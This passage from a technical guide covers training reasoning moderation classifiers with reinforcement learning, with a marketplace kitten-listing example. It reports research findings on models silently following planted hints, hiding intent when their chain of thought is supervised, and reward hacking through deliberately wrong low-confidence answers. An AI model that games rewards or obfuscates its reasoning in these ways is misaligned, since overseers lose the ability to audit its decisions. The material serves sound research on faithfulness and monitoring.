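CIR can reward the wrong kind of text when there are only two possible verdicts. The next table shows four invented justifications for the kitten listing. All end with a 95% probability of "violation", and the trainer truncates each one at ten different points.

| How the justification develops | Probability of "violation" at the ten points | CIR |
|---|---|---|
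| The verdict is clear from the first words | 0.95 throughout | 0 |
| It builds up fact by fact | 0.50 three times, 0.70 three times, 0.90 three times, 0.95 | 0.09 |
| It contains nothing useful until the end | 0.50 nine times, 0.95 | 0.18 |
| It argues for "no violation", then reverses | 0.05 nine times, 0.95 | 0.64 |

Most reviewers would probably prefer the justification that builds up fact by fact, but it gets half the reward of the one that holds everything back and a seventh of the reward of the one that misleads the reader until the last sentence. When all the verdicts in a group are right, only these differences and any format reward determine the update.

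Mendi and Bent tried a similar bonus on their speak-or-stay-silent task:

R = correct decision × (1 + 0.3 · dep)

Here dep is 1 if the model decides differently when its reasoning is cut short, and 0 otherwise. Because there are only two possible decisions, a correct decision can get the bonus only if the model decided incorrectly with the shortened reasoning.

The bonus had no measurable benefit. Macro-F1 was 0.536 before training, 0.520 after GRPO with a reward for accuracy alone, and 0.549 with the bonus. These differences are within the variation between repeated runs. The bonus also didn't make the decisions depend more on the reasoning.

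Mendi and Bent plausibly attribute much of the effect to the disturbed format, which pushed the model toward speaking up almost every time, as it does without reasoning. When they replaced the missing part of the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length, even more decisions changed than when they cut it. The model could therefore earn the bonus by depending on the presence of some reasoning text, whatever its content. A better bonus would compare the model's own partial reasoning with filler. In their tests, keeping the first half of the real reasoning pulled decisions back toward the original ones, so the content had a modest effect.

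They also found that the probability of the decision was close to 1 whether the reasoning was present, absent or corrupted. A measure like CIR is then near zero for almost every rollout. GRPO would still enlarge the small remaining differences by dividing by their standard deviation, so a team should check the spread of CIR on its own task before using it as a reward.

### Shuffling the steps instead of removing them

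The problem with cutting the reasoning short isn't limited to yes-or-no tasks. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, a study by a different group, argue that it rewards models for withholding information. Their alternative keeps every step but changes the order:

score = log-probability of the answer after the original reasoning − average log-probability after shuffled reasoning

A frozen copy of the starting model computes both terms, using two shuffled versions of each text. The trainer then ranks the right answers in a group by this score and adds a bonus for a high rank and a penalty for a low one, while wrong answers get neither.

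They trained Gemma-3-4B on two kinds of puzzle and tested it on held-out puzzles of the same kinds and on five new kinds. All values are percentages.

| Reward | Accuracy, familiar puzzles | Accuracy, new puzzles | Influential hints mentioned | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0 | 37.0 | 20.2 | 10.6 |
| Right answer only | 34.5 | 41.8 | 18.8 | 13.9 |
| CIR added | 32.5 | 34.2 | 10.7 | 19.1 |
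| SR added | 31.0 | 43.8 | 13.3 | 10.6 |
| CRoS added | 34.5 | 46.8 | 34.0 | 21.8 |

With CIR, accuracy on new puzzles fell below its level before training. This doesn't directly contradict the finding that accuracy held, which concerned the puzzles used in training. On those, accuracy fell by only two points here too. But the reasoning changed in the opposite direction. It shrank to an average of 316 tokens, compared with 1,890 when only the right answer was rewarded, and the share of informative steps was 31% instead of 52%. The two studies used different models and puzzles, and it isn't clear which difference matters. A team that tries a CIR reward should therefore track the length of the justifications and test on cases unlike those in training.

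CRoS avoided the shortening, but it would be hard to use for moderation. It leaves out any reasoning with fewer than four steps, and many good justifications have only two or three sentences. The order of the steps also matters much less in moderation. If a justification says that the kittens are alive, that there is a price and that the seller is a private person, the verdict is the same in any order, so a sound justification would score near zero. The ranking would then turn tiny, meaningless differences in score into full bonuses and penalties.

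### Hints that change the answer

The last two columns of the table come from a test with planted hints. Researchers add a sentence such as "A Stanford professor indicates that the answer is 32", select the cases where the hint changes the model's answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. The test follows *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, May 2025), whose title states its conclusion.

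The newer results, from 27 sets of puzzles, suggest that the problem remains, at least in small models. Rewarding only the right answer slightly lowered the share of influential hints that the model mentioned. Rewards for CIR and SR lowered it further, although they were meant to tie the answer to the reasoning. CRoS raised it, but only to 34%. For hints in the form of a user's opinion, the share was only 13%.

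The CRoS model was also the most sycophantic, meaning that it followed hints most often. If the sycophancy score is the share of answers that follow a hint, multiplying it by the share of hints that go unmentioned gives a rough rate of following hints silently. This rate would be about 14% after training with CRoS, 11% after training on right answers alone and 8% before any training. A model can therefore mention a larger share of hints and still follow more of them silently. Yu, Chen and colleagues suggest that a model that relies more on its reasoning is more susceptible to whatever appears in it, and think this may be unavoidable.

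The marketplace could run the same test by adding "Customer support has approved this listing" to listings that break a rule. It should report how many verdicts change and how many justifications mention the approval.

### Changing the input and checking the explanation

The hint test can also supply a reward. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, insert a word or a user's opinion into a question and compare the model's decisions with and without it. The reward is

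R = 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion and the decision changed, or if it does neither

and 0 otherwise. Suppose adding "rehoming" to the kitten listing changes the verdict to "no violation". An explanation that mentions rehoming earns 1, and one that discusses only the price earns 0. If the verdict stays the same, the explanation earns the reward by leaving the word out. Half of the insertions in the training data changed the decision, so a model that always or never mentioned them would earn only 0.5 on average.

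Cheah and colleagues trained two 8B models with GRPO on two labelling tasks, judging how one sentence relates to another and choosing the best answer to a question about a social situation. They measured the correlation between whether a model mentioned inserted text and whether that text had changed its decision. For random words, the correlation rose from near zero to 0.54 in Llama 3.1 and 0.40 in Qwen3. For users' opinions, they report 0.66 and 0.61, but they give the same two values for SFT models on a different test, so one pair may be a copying error.

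In that other test, the models had to answer a direct question about whether a word had changed their decision. SFT taught them to do this fairly well, but they still didn't mention the word when explaining a decision. Evidently, a model that can detect an influence doesn't disclose it without further training.

The results have several limitations. The reward used the model's decisions from before training, although these may have changed during training, and Cheah and colleagues didn't measure whether the decisions became less accurate. The explanations became shorter, especially those that didn't mention the insertion, and some of these left out an insertion that had changed the decision. Training on random words carried over only weakly to opinions in Llama (0.18) and not at all in Qwen.

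Testing one change at a time also misses grounds that would each justify the verdict alone. If someone adds "Puppies also available" to the kitten listing, the verdict is "violation" with or without that sentence, so the reward favors an explanation that leaves out the puppies. A moderation reviewer would want to know about them.

Another approach is to build the verdict and the explanation from the same facts. Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did this for faces in *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations*, using a supervised loss instead of reinforcement learning. Their system estimates which muscle movements are present and computes the emotion, or the presence of pain, from those estimates. During training it removes one movement at a time. The score for an emotion has to change if that movement is on a given list of the emotion's causes,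 and stay the same otherwise.

On images of people in pain, agreement between the movements that drove the prediction and a standard pain formula rose from 0.08 to 0.57. But the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the system separates pain from no pain, fell from 0.83 to 0.79. The quality of the list also matters. In the emotion task, agreement with the movements actually present was 0.24 with a list learned from data and 0.59 with a verified one. Explanations that a language model wrote freely were still unfaithful until Huynh and colleagues suppressed words for movements the system had not detected.

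A marketplace could do something similar for simple rules. The model would answer the three earlier factual questions, about live animals, a price and a registered shelter, and a short program would derive both the verdict and the notice from the answers. This design makes the verdict depend on the stated facts. The model can still get the facts wrong, but a reviewer can check and correct each one and see the verdict change.

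### The dispute over rewarding reasoning text

Researchers disagree about whether to apply training pressure to reasoning that people will later read as evidence. OpenAI found that strongly supervising this reasoning can teach models to hide their intent while continuing to misbehave.

In a classifier, a shortcut in the data could have a similar effect. Suppose listings from one region break the rules more often, and the model uses the region to reach its verdict. At first, some justifications mention the region, and an auditor can find them with a text search. If a judge then rejects every justification that mentions it, the model can still earn the full reward by using the region but citing the listing. The justifications look better, but the auditor's search no longer reveals the shortcut. The risk is greatest when relying on something the judge rejects increases the reward for the verdict.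 A judge that only checks for invented quotations creates little pressure to omit anything true.

A judge may also score reasoning highly because it sounds convincing. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites Chua and Evans (2025) as evidence that reward models scoring the whole reasoning favor unfaithful answers over faithful ones. The survey's explanation is that fluent, confident rationalizations score well.

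The argument for rewarding reasoning is that it can deteriorate without a reward. Meta's justifications shrank to a few empty words, and judge models trained on verdicts alone stopped comparing the two responses. Unrewarded reasoning can also become hard to read. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mix nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning before giving a coherent final response. The Claude models' reasoning was more legible.

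When a classifier's reasons are sent to sellers, it is hard to avoid rewarding readable text to some extent, because a seller can't use an empty or garbled notice. But an auditor who wants to know what drove the verdict is better served by text that was never rewarded for looking good, so one text is unlikely to serve both readers well.

### Private reasoning and a separate justification

The obvious compromise is to have the model reason in private, give a verdict, and then write a separate justification for the user. The judge receives the listing, the rule and the justification, but never the private reasoning. OpenAI has proposed a similar separation for monitoring AI systems, in which training uses only monitors without access to the reasoning.

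*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that this may not be enough, for two reasons. A model that learns to make its output look safe may start to make its reasoning look safe too. Later text also depends on earlier text, so if safe-looking reasoning tends to lead to safe-looking output, rewarding the output reinforces that reasoning. The paper proposes a mitigation for each problem.

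GRPO makes the second problem easy to see. Suppose all four rollouts on a listing have the right verdict and the judge accepts two of the justifications. The accepted rollouts get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. Standard GRPO applies these values to every token, including the private reasoning that the judge never saw. A trainer can prevent this by calculating two advantages:

| Part of the rollout | One advantage for everything | Separate advantages |
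|---|---|---|
| Private reasoning and verdict | +1 or −1 | 0, because all verdicts are right |
| Justification | +1 or −1 | +1 or −1 |

This removes the direct reward for private reasoning that leads to accepted justifications, but habits can still spread between the reasoning and the justifications because the same model writes both.

A second model could write the justification, but it would then be explaining a decision it didn't make. *RewardExplainer* (2026) does this for reward models that output only a score. It trains an explainer to propose why one response scored higher than another, then tests each reason by strengthening, weakening or removing the feature it cites and scoring the response again. A marketplace could check its notices the same way, by editing the cited fact in the listing and running the classifier again.

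Cheah and colleagues came close to testing the compromise on labelling tasks. Their models decided first, and GRPO then trained only on the explanation. The experiment shows that a reward can make a separate explanation more faithful. But they didn't compare this with rewarding the reasoning itself, and they didn't examine whether any private reasoning stayed candid, though keeping it candid is the main reason for separating the texts.

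A team that tries the compromise can measure this by planting hints and counting how often the private reasoning and the justification each mention the hints that changed the verdict. If the private reasoning mentions fewer of them during training, while hints change the verdict as often as before, rewarding the justification has probably affected the private reasoning too. The team should also save the private reasoning for auditors and never use it in later rewards or to select examples for the next round of fine-tuning.

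## Confidence scores, thresholds and whether to reason at all

A verdict alone doesn't tell a platform which decisions it can automate and which need a person. Suppose that removing a clean listing costs the marketplace £10, missing a violation costs £40 and a human review costs £2. If the classifier gives a probability p that a listing breaks the rules, the expected costs are:

- automatic removal: (1 − p) × £10
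- leaving the listing up: p × £40
- human review: £2

Removing the listing has the lowest expected loss when p is above 0.8, and leaving it up has the lowest when p is below 0.05. Between those thresholds, a person should review the listing.

A useful score has to rank violations above clean listings. For a cost calculation, it also has to be calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of listings with a score of 0.8 are violations. A team can often fix poor calibration after training by rescaling the scores, but this can't fix a poor ranking because it doesn't change their order.

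### Why the label probability ends up near 0 or 1

The obvious confidence score is the probability the model assigns to the label token. In a model that answers directly, this is P(y | q), where y is the label and q is the prompt with the listing and the rule. In a model that reasons first, it is P(y | r, q), where r is the reasoning. If r ends with "so this is a violation", the probability of the violation label is close to 1.

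In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each moderation case from three Qwen3 models before any fine-tuning. Between 95% and 99.8% of the answers gave their label a probability above 0.99, whether the label was right or wrong. When they replaced the reasoning with reasoning that had led to the opposite label in a different case, the models switched labels in 92% to 100% of the moderation cases, again with near certainty. The label token seems to repeat the reasoning's conclusion, with no separate check of whether it is right.

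A verdict-only reward can't correct this. Almost every rollout is equally certain, and the reward doesn't depend on certainty anyway.

### Averaging over several justifications

Liu and colleagues at Meta had the same problem with their moderation models. Their first remedy is to sample N justifications and average the label probabilities:

P(y | q) ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ P(y | rᵢ, q)

Suppose four justifications for the kitten listing give "violation" probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.02. The average is 0.745, so under the costs above the listing goes to a reviewer. A single sample would probably have scored about 0.99 and led to automatic removal.

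On Task2, averaging four random samples raised recall at 90% precision by 0.05 over a single answer generated without random sampling. Using more samples, up to 32, brought no further gain. One random sample alone raised recall by 0.03, so averaging added only about 0.02. Some of this is noise, because the gain with eight samples was also 0.03. Sampling temperatures between 0.7 and 1.0 worked best, because higher ones produced answers that the software couldn't read.

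Averaging over samples reveals a classifier's doubt only when its verdicts differ. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, resampled the reasoning of a 3B safety classifier and found that only 2.5% of its verdicts on text changed, so averaging would leave nearly all of that model's scores at the extremes. Reinforcement learning also tends to make verdicts more consistent, so averaging reveals less after training.

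### Deciding twice

Meta's other remedy changes the output format. After its reasoning, the model prints a first decision, then answers to several sub-questions (such as whether the content contains a web address), and then a final decision. For the kitten listing, the sub-questions could be the three factual ones suggested earlier.

| Scoring on Task3 | Area under the precision-recall curve | Recall at 90% precision |
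|---|---|---|
| Without this step | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| With this step | 0.89 | 0.59 |

A recall of 0.05 with an area under the curve of 0.77 suggests that the model ranked some clean content at the very top, so no threshold could reach 90% precision without missing almost every violation.

The improvement is large, but it comes from one task and has no confidence intervals. Liu and colleagues also don't say clearly which of the two decisions the score comes from. Both decisions come after the reasoning, so it isn't obvious why either score should be less polarized than before. A team that tries this should record both probabilities and use validation data to choose between them.

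### Fewer violations caught at 1% false alarms

Polarized scores do the most damage when a platform can accept very few false alarms. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, compared models with and without reasoning on safety classification and on detecting answers that their source text doesn't support. They measured accuracy at the default threshold, and recall when the threshold lets through false alarms on at most 1% of the clean cases. These are weighted averages over nine safety test sets and six hallucination test sets, in percent:

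| Model and task | Accuracy, reasoning | Accuracy, direct | Recall at 1%, reasoning | Recall at 1%, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned, safety | 80.6 | 76.9 | 13.8 | 40.0 |
| Lynx-8B, fine-tuned, hallucination | 83.0 | 71.9 | 35.4 | 46.5 |
| QwQ-32B, safety | 80.6 | 80.4 | 8.1 | 31.7 |
| QwQ-32B, hallucination | 85.8 | 81.4 | 39.2 | 51.8 |
| K2-Think, hallucination | 85.7 | 83.1 | 53.3 | 54.4 |

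In every row, reasoning raised accuracy and lowered recall at a 1% false-alarm rate, though K2-Think's recall barely fell. When Chegini and colleagues allowed 5% false alarms, Lynx-8B's recall was slightly higher with reasoning than without (60.5% against 59.0%), but the fine-tuned Llama's was still much lower (46.0% against 62.6%).

They traced the problem to the model becoming more certain of its mistakes as it reasons. In one example, the model put the probability that a harmless prompt was unsafe at 9% before reasoning and 99% after. Such mistakes score as high as real violations, so a threshold strict enough to exclude them also excludes real violations.

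The difference matters a great deal when violations are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 listings break the rules and the marketplace uses the fine-tuned Llama:

| Setting | Violations caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, default threshold | 77 | 1,515 | 5% |
| Reasoning, 1% false alarms | 14 | 99 | 12% |
| Direct answer, 1% false alarms | 40 | 99 | 29% |

Reasoning did help on CovidQA, a set of questions about medical articles, where QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of the unsupported answers with reasoning and 26.6% without it. Its false alarm rate there was only 2.4% even at the default threshold, which left few supported answers with scores as high as those of the unsupported ones.

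Chegini and colleagues also averaged the scores from the two modes, which raised recall on CovidQA to 79.2%. On the safety sets, averaging made Qwen2.5-14B almost as accurate as it was with reasoning (81.8%), with slightly better recall than direct answers (33.9% against 32.6%). Qwen2.5-32B had somewhat lower recall with averaging than with direct answers (33.0% against 36.1%). Averaging is worth testing because a direct answer takes little extra computation once the model has processed the prompt.

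Asking the model to state its confidence helped less than using the token probability. When QwQ-32B was prompted for a number from 0 to 100, its stated confidence gave a recall of 15.5% with reasoning and 10.0% without it, compared with 16.8% and 30.6% for the token probability. On several test sets, stated confidence gave a recall of zero. If a model gives hundreds of cases the same score of 95, no threshold can separate them. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probability in every moderation model it tested, but calibration is a different measure from recall. Stated confidence can be closer to the truth on average and still be too coarse for a strict threshold.

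These results don't rule out using reasoning when thresholds are strict. Each score came from one justification, without Meta's averaging, and none of the models had been trained with reinforcement learning on the classification task itself.

### Later tests

Na's later comparison supports the main finding. In the 3B classifier that reasons, 99.8% of the scores were at 0 or 1, and with 1% false alarms it kept only about a tenth of its recall. Na also trained a 2B classifier that returns only a score:

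| Measure | 3B, reasoning | 2B, score only |
|---|---|---|
| F1, harmful responses | 76.6 | 77.3 |
| F1, harmful requests | 78.7 | 75.9 |
| Time per verdict | 10.1 seconds | 0.07 seconds |

Excluding the half of the cases it was least sure about reduced the smaller classifier's error rate from 17.2% to 5.5%. The comparison isn't a controlled test, because the two models differ in their base model and training objective as well as in reasoning, and it covers only one reasoning classifier.

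Leaving out the reasoning doesn't guarantee reliable confidence scores either. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard, a strong classifier that answers directly, often gave wrong answers with more than 90% confidence. In *Safety-Flag*, Llama-3.1-8B was almost perfectly calibrated on harmful content but badly overconfident on harmless content. A team should therefore check calibration separately for each true label.

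### Correcting the label token during training

The most direct evidence on training comes from Yaldiz and colleagues, who trained on 500 cases from OpenAI's moderation dataset. They measured expected calibration error (ECE), which groups verdicts by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model is 99% sure of ten verdicts and gets eight right, the gap is 19 points. Each cell shows accuracy and then ECE, in percent:

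| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.2, 16.2 | 74.1, 24.3 | 81.8, 17.3 |
| SFT on labels, no reasoning | 83.7, 3.5 | 87.5, 5.3 | 88.1, 3.9 |
| GRPO with reasoning | 87.8, 12.2 | 89.0, 11.0 | 88.8, 10.7 |
| GRPO with calibration loss | 88.6, 8.7 | 89.6, 7.1 | 88.5, 7.1 |

After ordinary GRPO, the calibration error almost equals the share of wrong verdicts, as expected from a model that gives every verdict 100% confidence. GRPO's accuracy lead over SFT shrinks from four points in the smallest model to less than one in the largest.

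The calibration loss in the last row applies only to the label token, which no longer receives the GRPO advantage. Training pushes the label's probability toward 1 if the label is right, and toward an even split between the labels if it is wrong. Yaldiz and colleagues don't push a wrong label's probability below that, because the model might then print a label that contradicts its reasoning.

This target leaves some overconfidence in place. With two labels, if verdicts on a certain kind of listing are right with probability p, the average target for the printed label is p + (1 − p)/2, which is 0.9 at p = 0.8 and 0.8 at p = 0.6. If the model has learned this target well, a team can estimate p as 2c − 1, where c is the label probability, but it should check the estimate on held-out cases.

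### Rewarding honest confidence

A reward can also teach the model to state how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model print a confidence c after its answer and subtract the Brier score, the squared gap between that confidence and the outcome:

R = correct − (c − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 or 0. A confident mistake now costs more than a hesitant one:

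| Verdict and stated confidence | 0/1 reward | Reward with Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 95% | 1 | 0.998 |
| Right, 60% | 1 | 0.84 |
| Wrong, 60% | 0 | −0.36 |
| Wrong, 95% | 0 | −0.90 |

If a verdict has probability p of being right and the model states confidence c, the expected reward is p² − (c − p)². This is highest when c = p, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. At p = 0.6, the average reward is 0.36 for stating 60% and 0.24 for stating 95%, whereas a plain 0/1 reward averages 0.6 in both cases. Because p² grows with p, the model also does best by giving the verdict it finds most likely.

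On questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, accuracy was 62.1% with this reward and 63.0% with a plain one. Calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.03. On six other datasets it fell from 0.46 to 0.21, so the remaining error was still substantial. These are question-answering and mathematics tasks, so the results may not carry over to moderation.

GRPO can undo the incentive to give accurate confidence scores when it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Suppose the model is right on 60% of a certain kind of listing. On each listing, all rollouts give the same verdict, but half state 60% confidence and half state 80%.

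| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average lead over group mean | Average advantage after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | +0.02 | −0.2 |
| 80% | 0.96 | −0.64 | −0.02 | +0.2 |

The Brier score should favor reporting 60% confidence when the model is right 60% of the time, because overconfidence loses more reward on wrong verdicts than it gains on right ones. Dividing by each group's standard deviation makes the loss and the gain equally large. Since right verdicts are more common, the model then learns to overstate its confidence. Leaving out the division, or dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, avoids this.

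Other scoring rules can reward deliberate mistakes. The logarithmic score is also proper, but when it is added to the 0/1 correctness reward, a model that states 60% confidence in an answer with a 60% chance of being right receives −0.07 on average. It would receive 0, a higher reward, for choosing a label that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking and reports that it occurs on practical datasets. The paper also proves that the Brier score avoids this problem only if its weight is no larger than that of the correctness reward.

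With two labels, a model can't reliably choose the wrong one unless it can identify the right one. The danger that it will reliably give a wrong answer is greater with many labels, or if it can output something like "unclear" that counts as wrong.

*Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that changing the Brier weight trades accuracy against calibration, so a team should try several weights below that limit. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the Brier approach by having the model state its confidence during its reasoning. The entropy reward for hateful memes, described earlier, isn't a proper scoring rule.

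### Paying the model to abstain

A marketplace with human reviewers may not need the model to give a confidence score. Tan and colleagues describe a simpler scheme, in which the reward is 1 for a right verdict, 0 for "send to a reviewer" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong verdict. Abstaining has the higher expected reward whenever the model's chance of being right is below t. With t = 0.8, the reward for a wrong verdict is −4. A verdict with a 70% chance of being right then has an average reward of 0.7 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so the model should abstain. At 90%, the average reward is +0.5, so it should give a verdict.

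Standardizing rewards within groups causes a problem here too, because it removes the size of the penalty. If some rollouts on a listing abstain and the rest are wrong, a penalty of 4 has the same effect as a penalty of 0.1. A model that starts with 70% accuracy may also learn to abstain on everything, after which all rollouts get the same reward and GRPO can't learn from them. Training on verdicts first and allowing abstention later is therefore safer. There seems to be no published test of this scheme on a moderation classifier that reasons.

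### A second model for the score

A separate model can estimate how likely a verdict is to be right. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (2026) does this for security alerts. After GRPO, this model receives the alert, the reasoning and the verdict, and outputs "correct" or "incorrect" without reasoning. The probabilities of these two words give the score. For each label, the system ranks the verdicts by score and sets the "high confidence" threshold as low as the target precision allows.

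Damani and colleagues tested a similar arrangement on HotpotQA. Its calibration error was 0.07, close to the 0.03 they got with their reward, and it doesn't require retraining the classifier. But a second model needs extra computation on every case, and a persuasive justification for a wrong verdict might mislead it.

### Choosing between the two designs, or using both

Whether reasoning helps depends on the task. On some puzzles, models trained to answer directly did as well as those that reasoned. But training models to reason helped them find hallucinated passages. A marketplace should therefore compare the two approaches on its own listings.

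1. Set the operating point from the costs of each kind of mistake and the number of cases that reviewers can handle. Use the natural rate of violations, not the rate in a balanced test set.
2. Train a direct classifier on the same labels as the reasoning model, ideally from the same base model. Compare their recall at the chosen operating point, with the reasoning model's score averaged over about four samples. A test set with 500 clean listings allows only five false alarms at 1%, so several thousand are better.
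3. Add up the computing time. At the speeds Na measured, a million listings take about 2,800 GPU hours with reasoning and 19 without, if the processor handles them one at a time. Averaging over four samples could make the reasoning model up to four times as expensive.
4. Decide who needs a justification. An internal queue that only sorts listings for reviewers may not need any. A seller whose listing the marketplace removes does.

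| Situation | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| High volume, very few false alarms allowed, no justification needed | Direct classifier |
| Low volume, and a justification for every decision | Reasoning classifier with averaged scores |
| High volume, but only removals need a justification | Direct classifier first, reasoning for doubtful cases and possible removals |
| Direct and reasoning scores make different mistakes | Average of both scores |

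In the third row, the direct classifier decides which listings to pass to the reasoning model. *SafeLens* (2026) uses this design for video. It chooses the threshold by testing several values and measuring how many cases the fast classifier handles alone at each one, and how accurate it is on them. If the direct classifier handles 90% of a million listings alone, the total falls to about 300 GPU hours.

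The reasoning model should then make its own decision and explain it, rather than justify the direct classifier's. If the two decisions differ, a person should decide. Reviewers also need a random sample of the listings that the direct classifier cleared, because its high-confidence mistakes never reach the reasoning model.
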